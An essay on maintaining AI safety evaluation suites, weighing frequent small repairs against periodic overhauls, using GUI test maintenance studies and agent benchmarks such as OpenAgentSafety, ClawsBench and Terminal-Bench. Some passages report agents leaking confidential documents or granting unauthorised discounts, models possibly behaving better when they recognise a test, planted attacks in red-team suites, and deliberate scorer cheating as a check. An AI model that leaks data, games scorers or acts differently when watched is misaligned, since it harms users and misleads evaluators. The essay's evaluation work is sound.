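# Keeping AI safety evaluation suites current: frequent small repairs or periodic overhauls

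## What an evaluation suite consists of and how it goes out of date

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks or prompts for an AI system, together with the software that runs them and the rules that score them. Researchers usually call a published suite a benchmark. Capability suites measure how well a model does something useful, such as fixing a bug in a program, while safety suites measure how readily it does harm. Both go out of date as models improve and the software around them changes, and safety suites also go out of date as the harms they cover take new forms. A score that was informative at publication may be much less so two years later. A suite's maintainers then have to decide whether to repair it, replace some of its tasks or build a new version, and how often to do so.

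### The parts of a safety task

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety suite of 356 tasks set in a simulated office. It tests agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser and a command line. In one task, an employee asks the agent to fetch a confidential document from the company's file-sharing site and send its contents to someone with no right to see them, which the agent should refuse to do.

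The prompt is the written instruction, and the environment is everything the agent can touch. Here the environment includes local copies of a file-sharing site (OwnCloud), a code-hosting site (GitLab) and an issue tracker (Plane), which run in sealed software containers so that the agent's actions don't affect the real world. It also includes simulated colleagues, played by a second language model, GPT-4o. Each colleague has a persona and a goal hidden from the agent.

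The harness is the software that presents the task to the model, gives it tools and records what it does. This suite uses OpenHands, an open-source agent system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from the agent harness, which lets the model act. It also points out that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together.

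Two scorers then score the run. A Python script checks the final state of the office and returns 1 if, for example, the document reached the wrong person. A judge model, which is a language model used as a scorer (here GPT-4.1), reads the whole record and picks one of four labels: the agent never reached the harmful step, behaved safely, attempted the harm, or completed it. The script cannot detect a failed attempt, and the judge sometimes misses a leak that the script catches.

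The resulting number needs a baseline to give it meaning. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared seven models and found unsafe rates from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini, based on the judge's labels and counting only runs that reached the harmful step. This comparison ranks the models but does not show how often a human clerk would send the document. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a second simulated office with mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services, lists the lack of a human baseline among its limitations.

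The restriction to runs that reached the harmful step matters because an agent that fails earlier can look safe. On the document task, GPT-4o looked only in its local files, found nothing, and told the unauthorised colleague to get the document himself. Nothing leaked, but GPT-4o was not being cautious. In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues distinguish agents that are "safe because unable" from those that are "safe because careful", and any safety suite for agents has to keep making this distinction as models become more able.

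### How each part ages

Local copies of websites change only when somebody changes them, which keeps the tasks running. But the copies become outdated as the real sites, such as GitLab, change. A suite that sends agents to live websites can instead break whenever a page moves. ClawsBench checked its mock services against requests and responses recorded from real accounts, which exposed 11 recurring classes of bug. Somebody has to make new recordings when Google or Slack revises a service.

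The simulated colleagues and the judge run on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI will withdraw both models from its standard API, the interface through which other software calls its models, on 14 January 2027, after three months' notice. Anyone who runs the office suite in its original form will then need to replace both. Changing a model's name in a settings file takes a minute, but the effect on the scores could be large because GPT-4.1 was a lenient judge. On a sample of GPT-4o runs, two human experts labelled 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled 36% unsafe. A better judge could therefore double the measured rate of harm with no change in the model under test.

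The baseline also goes out of date as OpenAI retires models. The original comparison covered seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and GPT-5 leaves the API on 11 December 2026. After that, nobody without special access can run those two models on a changed suite to measure how much the change itself moved the scores. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation tools, including graders, and directed users to another product.

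Harnesses change too. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* presents the second generation of OpenHands as a complete architectural redesign. According to a notice in the OpenHands benchmark repository, which lists OpenAgentSafety, its suites are being migrated from the old generation to the new. Changing harnesses can shift a safety score. In ClawsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 23% of safety runs on one harness and 33% on another, a gap the researchers traced to the second harness's more permissive design. Two other harnesses made a difference of three points or less, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

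A harness fault can also go unnoticed until a new model behaves differently from earlier ones. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of one engineer's experience, describes a newer model that habitually limited the size of its database queries and so avoided a defect in the harness. Much of the model's apparent improvement vanished once the engineer repaired the harness.

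Scorers can reject correct answers, and they can miss harmful behaviour. On CORE-Bench, a capability suite, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%, though it is unclear how much of the rise came from the scorer alone. In safety suites, missing harm is the more worrying error. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to revise their scripts several times, against the behaviour of actual agents, before the scripts caught the various ways of carrying out a forbidden action, and a later model that finds another way would pass.

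A suite can also become saturated, when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. On SWE-bench Verified, a capability suite of programming problems, models went from 40% to above 80% in a year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how the easy tasks stop distinguishing models first, and the share of tasks that still do shrinks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found more saturation in older suites and less in larger ones, which can detect smaller differences between high-scoring models.

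Contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, is a risk for any suite whose files are public, such as OpenAgentSafety. A model that has seen the document task in training may refuse that request but comply with a similar one, and the total score would not show the difference. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without results for each task, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from real improvement or contamination.

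What counts as harmful may change, which researchers call concept shift. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary change too fast for any fixed set of examples to stay current. Workplace rules change too. In one OpenAgentSafety task, a customer talks the agent into a steep discount it has no authority to give, but the same act would be normal at a firm that lets its agents negotiate prices.

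Models and their developers cause two further kinds of ageing. A developer who knows the attacks in a published suite can train a model against them, which raises its score even if the model would still fail against new attacks. A model may also show evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, and behave better than it would in real use. Mock offices contain many clues that could reveal a test. In ClawsBench, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs on one harness because of a warning that authentication was disabled, but continued on another harness despite the same warning. Those refusals contributed to its unsafe rate of 7%, the lowest of the six models. An artefact of the mock office therefore made the model look safer, although this does not prove that GPT-5.4 recognised a test.

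### Repair, refresh and overhaul

A repair makes an existing task run or score correctly again without changing what it measures. A refresh replaces some tasks with new ones of the same kind. An overhaul revises or replaces a large part of the suite, and the maintainers release the result as a new version. The table gives the smallest change that can deal with each kind of ageing.

| Kind of ageing | Smallest adequate change | What remains difficult |
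|---|---|---|
| Software, website or harness changes | Repair | The next release may break it again |
| Scorer rejects valid answers or misses harm | Repair | Earlier runs need rescoring |
| Judge model withdrawn | Repair | The new judge needs a check against human labels |
| Tasks in training data | Refresh | New tasks leak in their turn |
| Known attacks patched | Refresh | A new type of attack calls for an overhaul |
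| Harm changes its form | Refresh, or overhaul if the definition itself has moved | People may disagree about the new definition |
| Saturation | Overhaul | Harder tasks may measure something else |
| Model recognises the test | Overhaul of the environment | Better realism may only postpone recognition |

Repairing a saturated suite doesn't help, because nothing in it is broken. Refreshing it doesn't help either if the new tasks are as easy as the old. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows what an overhaul involves. The first OSWorld, a capability suite for agents that operate a computer through its screen, scored runs with scripts that inspected files, settings and databases. The new version has long tasks, a model that judges the open-ended checkpoints and another that plays the user. Both models had to be validated separately against human labels.

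Diagnosing a suite's problems is harder than the table suggests. CORE-Bench seemed to have years of use left when the score was 42%, but repairing it raised the score to 95%, close to the ceiling, which showed that it needed an overhaul. Low scores can mislead in the same way, and Anthropic treats a task that no strong model ever passes as more likely to be broken than hard.

*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes that refreshing a suite with new tasks reduces the risk of contamination but creates a trade-off between comparability over time and cost. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes saturation, contamination, a high error rate and drift in meaning as grounds for retiring a suite. The field has no settled norms for when to retire, revise or supplement a safety suite, whereas software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, as Li and colleagues observe in their study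 of safety-suite developers. Suites that depend on GPT-4.1 generally have no published end date, even though the model itself has a published shutdown date.

### How often, and how much each time

How often to change a suite and how much to change each time are separate questions, but arguments about upkeep tend to combine them. The 2016 study of automated interface tests at Saab and Siemens, for instance, concluded that frequent small repairs take less effort than rare large ones, a comparison in which both frequency and size vary. A team could also make large changes often, by writing an entirely new suite for every model, or small changes rarely, by leaving a suite alone for three years and then correcting one faulty scorer. If frequent small repairs do take less effort, the reason might be that the team catches faults early or that each job is small, and the two explanations lead to different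 advice.

The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how much a change affects the scores, which is what matters to anyone who reads them. Switching to a new judge model takes a one-line edit but may move every score in the suite, while replacing fifty tasks with others of the same difficulty may hardly move the average.

### Capability, safety and red-team suites

Most of what researchers know about how suites go out of date comes from capability suites, and only part of it applies to safety. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety suites and attributes the difference to norms and context. GPT-5 is plainly more capable than GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it can help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could never produce. Whether an output counts as harmful depends on who uses it and for what, so a safety scorer can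 go out of date even if its code still works.

Once every model passes a capability suite, the suite is no longer useful for ranking them. The same result on a safety suite may be good news, and the suite can stay in use as what Anthropic calls a regression suite, where the aim is a pass rate near 100% and any drop is a warning. The danger is treating a high score as evidence about harms the suite doesn't test. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the suites they reviewed test only predefined, known risks.

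Safety suites also differ in what they test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers both AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out openly harmful requests, and SafePro, which tests whether they stay safe in professional work across 51 occupations. Tests of openly harmful requests will probably saturate first, since those requests are the easiest to train a model to refuse. In OpenAgentSafety's office tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of those with a malicious user and in 86% of those where the user meant no harm and the danger came from the circumstances.

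A red-team suite is a collection of attacks meant to provoke bad behaviour. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) contains 180 attack cases built on 15 tasks from an existing capability suite. The attacks are hidden in large simulated workspaces where agents do finance, legal and consulting work. The paper reports how often each attack succeeded and, where applicable, how often the agent came across the planted material. Without the second figure, evaluators couldn't tell whether a falling success rate meant that models had learned to resist the attacks or had stopped opening the relevant files. Red-team suites probably go out of date fastest of the three, because developers can learn from every published attack what to defend against. Anything that goes wrong with the underlying capability tasks also affects *APEX-Harm*.

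People hold three main views on how to keep safety suites current. Some favour frequent small repairs as faults appear. Others prefer to leave suites unchanged between periodic overhauls, so that everyone reports results on the same test. A third group would write new tests for every model. The three groups disagree about what upkeep costs, whether scores stay comparable, whether anyone can notice that a test is out of date, and who should own and pay for a suite.

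## What the industrial study of interface tests found

The finding that frequent small repairs cost less than rare large ones comes from research on ordinary software testing that involved no AI system. The research studied visual GUI tests, which are scripts that check a program through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows and buttons on the screen. Each script imitates a human tester by searching the screen for a stored picture of a button, clicking the match, and checking that the expected result appears.

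Earlier interface tests either clicked on fixed screen coordinates, and broke when a button moved, or identified buttons by their internal properties, which required access to the program's code libraries. Tests that use image recognition work on any program that a person can see, but a redesigned icon stops the script until somebody supplies a new picture. The parts of an AI evaluation suite that interact with other software, such as the desktop applications in OSWorld, can break in much the same way. Interface tests do not face saturation or contamination, so this evidence applies only to repairs.

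### Two rounds of repair at Saab

Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*, measured the upkeep of automated interface tests at Saab, which develops air-traffic management software in Växjö, Sweden. The tested program, called System X in the paper, handled runway and radar control and had about 100,000 lines of code. An earlier research project had turned 31 of its manual tests into scripts, but Saab then used them so little that the suite no longer ran on the current version. The scripts averaged 306 lines of code and eight steps, many of which would count as separate tests elsewhere.

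Saab gave the researchers two weeks with a reference system. They picked 15 tests that covered easy and hard cases, and added one new test and six support scripts for jobs such as starting simulators. A researcher and a Saab expert together updated these 22 scripts from version 1.0 of System X to version 2.0. They then adapted the repaired scripts to System Y, a variant built for another airport, with small differences in appearance and function. The first task represented upkeep after long neglect, and the second represented regular upkeep. The pair timed each script from the start of work until it ran successfully, including test runs.

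| | Update from 1.0 to 2.0 | Move to System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for 22 scripts | 41.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Mean per script, as published | 110 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median per script | 100 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Mean time on logic | 66 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mean time on images | 47 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Scripts with changes to logic | 21 | 6 |

The individual times give slightly higher means than the published ones, 113 and 24.5 minutes, but the difference is too small to matter. Every script took less time in the move to System Y than in the update. A Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of measurements by their ranks, gave p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

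A few scripts account for much of the work. One test took 150 of the 540 minutes spent on System Y. The same test had taken 315 minutes in the update, more than twice the 145 minutes it had taken to write. It also took 9 minutes to run on System X and 19 on System Y, and the pair had to wait for a run to check each fix.

Writing each script had taken 252 minutes on average. Alégroth and colleagues report that upkeep took 61.5% as long as development for the update and 17.5% as long for the move, but the means in their table give 44% and 9%. They probably averaged the scripts' individual ratios in some form, since a simple average of those ratios gives 67% and 18%. That method gives a 20-minute script as much weight as a 700-minute one, so 44% and 9% are the better guide for budgeting a whole suite.

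### What made repairs slow

A script's logic is its sequence of steps and conditions, and its images are the pictures it looks for. In the update, logic and images took similar amounts of time, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.90). In the move to System Y, logic took much less time than images (p = 0.014) because most scripts needed no logic changes. Replacing an image is easy, but changing a step in a long scenario can disrupt every step after it.

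Alégroth and colleagues infer that regular upkeep saves money because a team then seldom has to fix logic and images together. This is plausible for safety-critical software, where they assume that the graphics change more often than the functions. But frequent repair doesn't remove the work that changes of function create. If version 2.0 adds a step to a runway procedure, somebody has to add it to the script, whether in the same week or a year later. The 23-minute average comes from a move with few such changes, so it probably understates the time regular upkeep would take over a whole development cycle.

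The researchers also rate 13 factors by how much time each can add to a repair. They based the ratings on their own observations, the interviews and earlier literature, because they did not measure the factors separately. The number of images and the tester's experience each add a few minutes. The gap between the old and new versions, the factor that frequent upkeep reduces, can add as much as an hour. Long tests, loops and branches, and simulators can each add more than an hour. Missing functions in the program, missing simulator support, defects in the program and limits of the testing tool can each prevent a repair altogether. Going by these ratings, a team with long, branching tests might save more time by splitting them up than by repairing them more often.

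Repair time was very hard to predict. Before the work began, a researcher compared the written test specifications for the different systems and rated the expected effort for each script from 1 to 10. The ratings' correlation with the time actually spent was 0.17 for the update and 0.07 for the move, so reading the specifications would have given Saab little help in deciding which scripts to repair first.

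### Working through the cost model

To estimate costs over time, Alégroth and colleagues modelled a suite of 70 scripts, one for each manual test of the system, over a development cycle of 60 weeks. A team that waits until the end of the cycle repairs all 70 at once:

70 × 110 minutes = 7,700 minutes, or about 128 hours.

A team that repairs scripts as they break fixes two a week:

2 × 60 × 23 minutes = 2,760 minutes, or 46 hours.

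The second team makes more repairs, 120 instead of 70, but each takes about a fifth of the time. Its advantage disappears if scripts break often enough. At *n* repairs a week, regular upkeep takes *n* × 60 × 23 minutes, which equals the first team's 7,700 when *n* is about 5.6. That is roughly 335 repairs over the cycle, or 4.8 for each script.

The rate of two a week was an assumption, which three Saab practitioners confirmed as an upper limit because their system changed slowly. A faster-changing program would break more scripts, but it would probably also increase the work in the big round. The calculation treats that work as fixed, so the real break-even rate may be higher than 5.6.

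Another problem with the model is that it underestimates the time regular upkeep takes. The 23 minutes is an average over all 22 scripts, but the pair recorded no work on either logic or images for seven of them in the move to System Y. In the model, both weekly repairs are to broken scripts. The 15 scripts that the pair did edit took an average of 35 minutes each. At that rate, regular upkeep takes 70 hours, and the break-even rate falls to about 3.7 repairs a week. Regular upkeep still takes less time than the 128-hour big round, but the difference is much smaller than with the original figures.

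For comparison, *Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts* (2019) followed the tests of a hybrid mobile application, one built partly from web pages, through successive releases. Each release broke 3–4% of the test methods, and 30% of the visual ones needed at least one change over the whole period. At 3–4%, a suite of 70 scripts would need two or three repairs per release. A team with weekly releases would stay below the break-even rate, but one that released every working day could go well above it, unless its smaller releases also broke fewer tests. Saab's long scripts may break more often than these test methods because each has more places to fail.

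Even regular upkeep took a lot of time compared with testing by hand, which took only about 7% of project time at Saab. In the model, automation breaks even on time after 180 weeks with regular upkeep and after 532 weeks, about ten years, with one big round per cycle. The gap is wide because automation saves little time even with regular upkeep. Writing 70 scripts takes about 294 hours, so breaking even in 180 weeks requires saving about 1.6 hours a week. Upkeep in big rounds takes about 1.4 hours a week more than regular upkeep, which uses up most of that saving. In a hypothetical project that spends 20% of its time on testing, automation with regular upkeep breaks even in 45 weeks. These figures leave out the value of finding faults sooner, and the pair found eight defects while working on the scripts.

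The researchers also interviewed three testers at Siemens Medical, which develops medical record systems. The team there had introduced visual testing seven months earlier, had automated about 100 of its 500 manual tests, and ran the scripts several times a week. This is closer to frequent upkeep than anything at Saab. One tester reported that maintenance could take up to 60% of the weekly time spent on test automation, including the time to run the scripts. Scripts that had worked three weeks before would fail because they no longer waited long enough for the program to respond. Two of the three testers considered this much maintenance feasible and the third did not, though all three would recommend the tool to other teams. Siemens had no comparable suite with infrequent upkeep, so the interviews don't show whether waiting longer between repairs would have taken more time overall.

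### Whether frequency explains the saving

Nobody at Saab maintained the suite regularly during the study. Alégroth and colleagues acknowledge that they took two snapshots and did not follow upkeep over time, and that System Y was a variant of System X, not a later version of it. Saab's experts judged that System Y differed less from version 2.0 than version 2.0 did from version 1.0. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a small change in the program takes less work to handle than a large one.

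Showing that frequent repair takes less work would require comparing a large change with all the small changes that add up to it. Suppose version 2.0 had arrived in five stages, each requiring 23 minutes of work per script. Repairing the scripts at each stage would have taken 115 minutes per script, slightly more than the 110 minutes for doing everything at once. With four stages, it would have taken 92 minutes, less than the single large repair. The Saab data don't establish which case is more realistic, because the small change and the large one were different changes. Whether frequent repair saves time depends on how fast repair time grows as changes accumulate.

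Another difficulty is that the pair turned to System Y just after spending more than 40 hours on the same scripts. During the update they had also moved the images for all the tests into one shared support script, so that replacing an image there corrected every test that used it. The time this took counted towards the update, but much of the benefit came in the move to System Y. Part of the apparent saving from frequent repair may therefore have come from this overhaul of the scripts.

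Between the two rounds, the average time per script fell by about 59 minutes for logic and 30 minutes for images. Moving the pictures into one place should mainly have shortened the work on images, so it probably explains no more than about a third of the saving. Familiarity with the scripts could explain some of the rest. A statistical test of the size of the change can't separate these influences, because the same two people took all 22 scripts through the same two rounds in the same order. Having a second pair start with System Y would have helped to separate them.

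### Many small steps against one large step

Another 2016 study, *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco), made the comparison that is missing at Saab, although software did most of the repairs. It used seven open-source web applications and tests recorded in a browser. A recorded test finds each element of a page by a locator, such as the name of a text field, and breaks when a developer changes that name. An existing repair tool called WATER compares the old page with the new one and looks for the element that best matches the old locator. The researchers applied WATER in one jump from each release to the next, and then again step by step through the versions in between, so both routes covered the same changes.

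The single jump repaired 1,431 of 4,948 broken locators, or 29%, while the small steps repaired 4,420, or 89%. The paper illustrates the difference with a login page whose developers change some attributes of the username field in one version and its name in the next. Enough of the field stays the same at each step for the tool to match it. In a single jump, everything the tool relies on has changed, so it finds no match.

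The small steps also created extra work. The tests needed 8,828 repairs at intermediate versions, partly because a field that developers rename twice needs two repairs in small steps but only one in a single jump. The tool handled 8,034 of these. That left people with 1,322 repairs, made up of the other 794 and the 528 locators still broken at the end, compared with 3,517 after the single jump.

The first author had earlier spent about 40 hours repairing 155 breakages in one of the applications by hand, or roughly 15 minutes each. At that rate, the small steps would save about 550 hours of human work across the seven applications and would add less than seven hours of computing.

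Without the tool, a person following the small steps would face at least 8,828 repairs, compared with 4,948 after the jump. The small steps would save time only if each repair took less than 56% as long as a repair after the jump. Hammoudi and colleagues thought repairs at intermediate versions might well be easier, but they also suggested that fixing many breakages together could spread the effort of getting started over more repairs. They did not measure which effect was larger.

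Their count also leaves out the time needed to check automatic repairs. WATER can produce a test that runs to the end but no longer tests what its author intended, so the first author inspected the repaired tests by hand. Checking every automatic repair would require at least 6,600 more checks for the small steps than for the single jump, and at about five minutes each, those checks would take up all the human time saved. Such checks would be hard to skip in a safety suite, where a model might look safe only because a badly repaired task never led the agent to the harmful step.

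*WATERFALL* is nonetheless better evidence for frequent repair than the Saab experiment, because it holds the total change constant. It covers only one repair tool and only broken locators, which caused about 74% of the breakages in the researchers' earlier study of similar tests.

### Upkeep over several years

The idea that neglected tests decay is older than either study. Berner, Weber and Keller (2005) drew lessons from a dozen industrial projects and proposed a theoretical model of maintenance costs, but gave no measured costs to support it. Alégroth and colleagues cite this paper for the observation that test suites degrade unless teams use and maintain them often. But a team could use and maintain its tests on different schedules, for example by running them every night to find faults at once and saving the repairs for the end of the month. Saab's suite had gone without use or maintenance,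 so its condition doesn't show how much of the damage regular runs alone would have prevented.

Alégroth and Feldt (2017), in *On the long-term use of visual gui testing in industrial practice*, describe how the music-streaming company Spotify used visual testing over several years. They interviewed five employees, held two workshops and sent the interviewees a short survey. Spotify adopted visual testing in 2011 and later dropped it in most projects, mainly because updating the images took too much work and the tool supported mobile devices poorly. The application looked slightly different on each operating system, so one design change could require new images in several suites. Some tests also logged in through Facebook, whose pages changed without warning, and one employee recalled a period spent only on updating images for the Facebook test. Employees found the upkeep manageable for the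 desktop application, which changed less, but not for the mobile ones.

Spotify's replacement was a test interface, a set of access points in the application's code that let a test operate the application without relying on the screen. If a developer's change breaks an access point, the program fails to compile and the developer sees the error immediately. This design makes repairs frequent, because nobody can continue until the access point works again. The interface also removed the need to maintain images.

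The tests covered less because they no longer checked the visible screen. One employee noted that they would not detect if the application appeared upside down. Spotify also removed the access points before release, so the version it tested differed slightly from the one customers received. An interviewee believed that upkeep took less work than before, but added that the company had also hired dedicated staff and improved its process. Alégroth and Feldt had no measurements of repair time, so they could not separate these causes. Their interviews suggest that the design of a test and the pace of change around it can matter more than the repair schedule. AI suites that use live websites have the same problem as Spotify's Facebook tests.

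Later research covers more projects but provides less information about the work involved. *Investigating the adoption and maintenance of web GUI testing* traced how interface tests and the programs they test changed together in 472 web applications on GitHub, and found that projects with such tests generally maintained them consistently. Long-term upkeep is therefore possible in open-source projects. But edit histories don't show how many hours each edit took, and projects that maintain their tests may be better run in other ways. *Why many challenges with GUI test automation (will) remain*, a review of 49 publications, reports that the industry has struggled with some of the same problems for more than a decade and seems to have made limited progress.

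### Repair with language models

Language models can now write many of the repairs that the pair at Saab made by hand. The break-even rate depends on the ratio of the effort a large repair takes to the effort a small one takes, so if a model halved both, frequent repair would still lose its advantage at 5.6 breakages a week, as in the Saab calculation. Frequent repair gains only if models are better at small changes than at large ones, as WATER was.

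*Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that real changes are small enough for this. It examines more than 2,500 cases in which developers of popular open-source Java projects changed both a program and its unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code). Of the broken tests, 70.9% called several methods that had changed. Earlier repair techniques had concentrated on changes to a single method, so their success rates may not carry over to these cases. Even a team that repairs its tests after every saved change will often face several connected changes.

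*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents find and fix faults in a company's interface test scripts. The paper relies on anonymised, aggregated observations from a prototype and does not release the execution logs or screenshots. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the cost of a repair from the raw records or check whether the repaired scripts still test the same thing.

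Deciding whether to keep a broken test is a separate task from repairing it. Practitioners interviewed for *Exploring the Integration of Large Language Models in Industrial Test Maintenance Processes* (2024) said teams should regularly review their tests and remove those that are redundant or no longer relevant. One described a fault that went unnoticed after colleagues had removed a test.

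## The case for frequent small repairs

People who favour frequent repairs treat an evaluation suite as software that needs maintenance for as long as anyone uses it. The fullest statement of this view concerns Terminal-Bench, a capability suite that tests agents on command-line work. In *Continuous Benchmarks*, the project's lead, Ryan Marten, writes that teams usually spend months building a set of tasks, release it hoping nobody notices the faults, and correct it months later only if they have to. He would rather release tasks early, encourage users to report faults, and publish corrections often.

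The effects of small changes are easier to diagnose. If a team corrects one scorer and a model's score rises by four points, the team knows why. If it corrects 300 faults, moves to a new cloud provider and updates its agent software all at once, it needs many extra runs to find out how much each change contributed.

With frequent repair, fewer published results also rest on faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores across 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens (units of text) that agents had used in failed attempts had gone to solvable work. A similar error in a safety suite could do more damage, because a developer may rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model.

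Regular work also keeps people familiar with the suite. At Saab, that familiarity may have shortened the second round of repairs. University groups write many AI suites, and a student who knows why a scorer ignores blank lines may have graduated by the time somebody needs to change the scorer.

Safety suites may need frequent repairs more than capability suites do. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 suites for faults. The agent reported at least one major fault, which makes a task unsolvable, in 42.2% of the tasks from safety and alignment suites. This was the highest share among the nine domains, compared with 14.1% for coding and 25.7% overall. About half the faults in the safety suites concerned scoring. These figures are rough because the agent sometimes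 raises false alarms.

Regular repairs can also help scorers detect new ways of doing harm. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of a check that looks for a stolen file in one place and misses it if the agent saves it under another name. They suggest running a slower, more expensive verifier once over an enlarged set of tasks. The verifier is a language model that inspects the files and accounts an agent leaves behind. Wherever it disagrees with the suite's fixed checks, the maintainers can write a new fixed check, which costs little to run.

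### How a team makes small repairs

The work starts with pinning dependencies, which means fixing the exact version of every outside program a task uses. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with pre-built container images for its tasks, so the software inside them could not change. But in May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that nine tasks had changed anyway because they relied on internet resources outside the images. A team therefore has to store its own copy of whatever a task downloads, or accept that the task will need repairs.

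Automatic checks run whenever anybody edits a task. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a contributor to the suite who works for a data vendor, describes the two basic ones. A stored reference solution must receive full marks, which shows that the task can still be solved, and an agent that does nothing must receive none. Before accepting a task, the maintainers also run strong agents on it and read the records of those runs. They tell another agent to cheat, and if it succeeds, the scorer needs fixing.

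A safety suite would have to adapt the do-nothing check, since an agent that does nothing harms nobody. It could keep three scripted runs for each task: one that does the work safely, one that commits the harm and one that does nothing. The scorer should pass the first, flag the second and count the third as uninformative. If it passes the third, a task that has stopped working will make every model look safe.

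These checks do not catch everything. After assembling Terminal-Bench 3.0, the Snorkel contributor tested whether the hardest tasks were solvable and found a few that were not, although all had passed every check. In some, the instructions did not match what the scorer tested. In others, the time limit was too short for the work the reference solution required. Running tasks in parallel and back to back exposed further failures that had not appeared in a single clean run.

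Users find many of the remaining faults, so the team needs a public log of user reports and its responses to them. Terminal-Bench's maintainers decide whether each reported fault is real and record repairs in a changelog for each task. Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, helped repair 11 of the 28 tasks in the May release.

When a task turns out to be faulty, the team should try to fix the scorer before changing the task itself. The instructions and environment then stay the same, so the team can rescore saved results without rerunning any model. Terminal-Bench makes this possible by running the agent and the scorer in separate containers and storing the files that pass between them. This can save a lot of compute, since a single leaderboard run of Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens.

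Each change also gets a version number, which shows what to do with earlier results. Terminal-Bench uses three numbers, as in 4.0.0:

| Number that goes up | Typical change | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Documentation, or pinning a dependency | Reuse them |
| Second | A scorer that was too strict or easy to cheat | Score the saved output again |
| First | Instructions, tools, time limits or the set of tasks | Run the models again |

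The suite's own version number reflects the largest change to any of its tasks. The update from 3.0 to 4.0 repaired 19 tasks, gave agents more time and computing power, and removed eight tasks. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had public solutions, two had unresolved problems, and models had refused the other two. Developers of a safety suite might want to keep tasks that models refuse, since refusal is often the behaviour they are trying to measure.

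*every benchmark is broken*, an essay on LessWrong, had earlier called for a Terminal-Bench 2.1 that would appear within days of an audit and fix only the faults the audit found. According to the Snorkel account, the Terminal-Bench team instead collects fixes for periodic releases, because a full rerun of the leaderboard is the best time to change anything that affects every task. Even the strongest supporters of frequent small repairs therefore compromise by running checks on every edit but changing the scores only every few months.

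### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld is the closest AI counterpart of the Saab case, because its tasks involve using real programs and websites. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented 369 tasks, such as editing a picture or changing a browser setting. At first the best model completed 12% of them, while people completed 72%.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the upkeep of OSWorld, which the University of Hong Kong lab released in April 2024. The lab had spent over 400 person-hours on four rounds of checks before the release, and it spent hundreds more on upkeep over the following 15 months. Outside institutions had still pointed out about 300 faults by the summer of 2025, and about ten people spent some two months fixing them.

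If all ten worked full time, the overhaul took about 3,200 hours, which is eight times as long as the original checks and almost 11 hours per fault. This estimate is probably too high, since the lab credits the fixes to students, who may have had other work. The Saab pair needed less than two hours for each neglected script, but they did not have to work out how to test each function fairly.

The faults were varied, and most had a simple remedy once somebody had found them:

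| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed web pages | Apple altered the addresses of its product comparison pages | Check addresses instead of page structure, and allow approximate matches |
| Blocked access | A car-hire site began to show CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep out automated visitors | Connect through a proxy, or switch to a similar site |
| Expired dates | A booking fell outside the period in which the site took reservations | Widen the booking window, and calculate dates from the current day |
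| Ambiguous instructions | "Resize" could refer to a whole image or to one of its layers | Specify the object, file format or location |
| Scorer too narrow | A task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and the scorer didn't allow for both ways of treating the blank line between them | Accept every valid result |
| Setup too fast | The suite moved the cursor before the word processor had opened the document | Wait until the program is ready |

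Only some of these faults developed after release. Web pages change and dates expire, but the ambiguous instructions and narrow scorers were there from the start, and four rounds of checks had missed them. Some were noticed only when an agent found a solution that nobody had considered. For example, the original team had marked one task as impossible because the code editor VS Code has no built-in setting for a background image, but an agent could install an extension that adds one. Maintainers should expect more such discoveries as agents improve, even in a suite whose software never changes.

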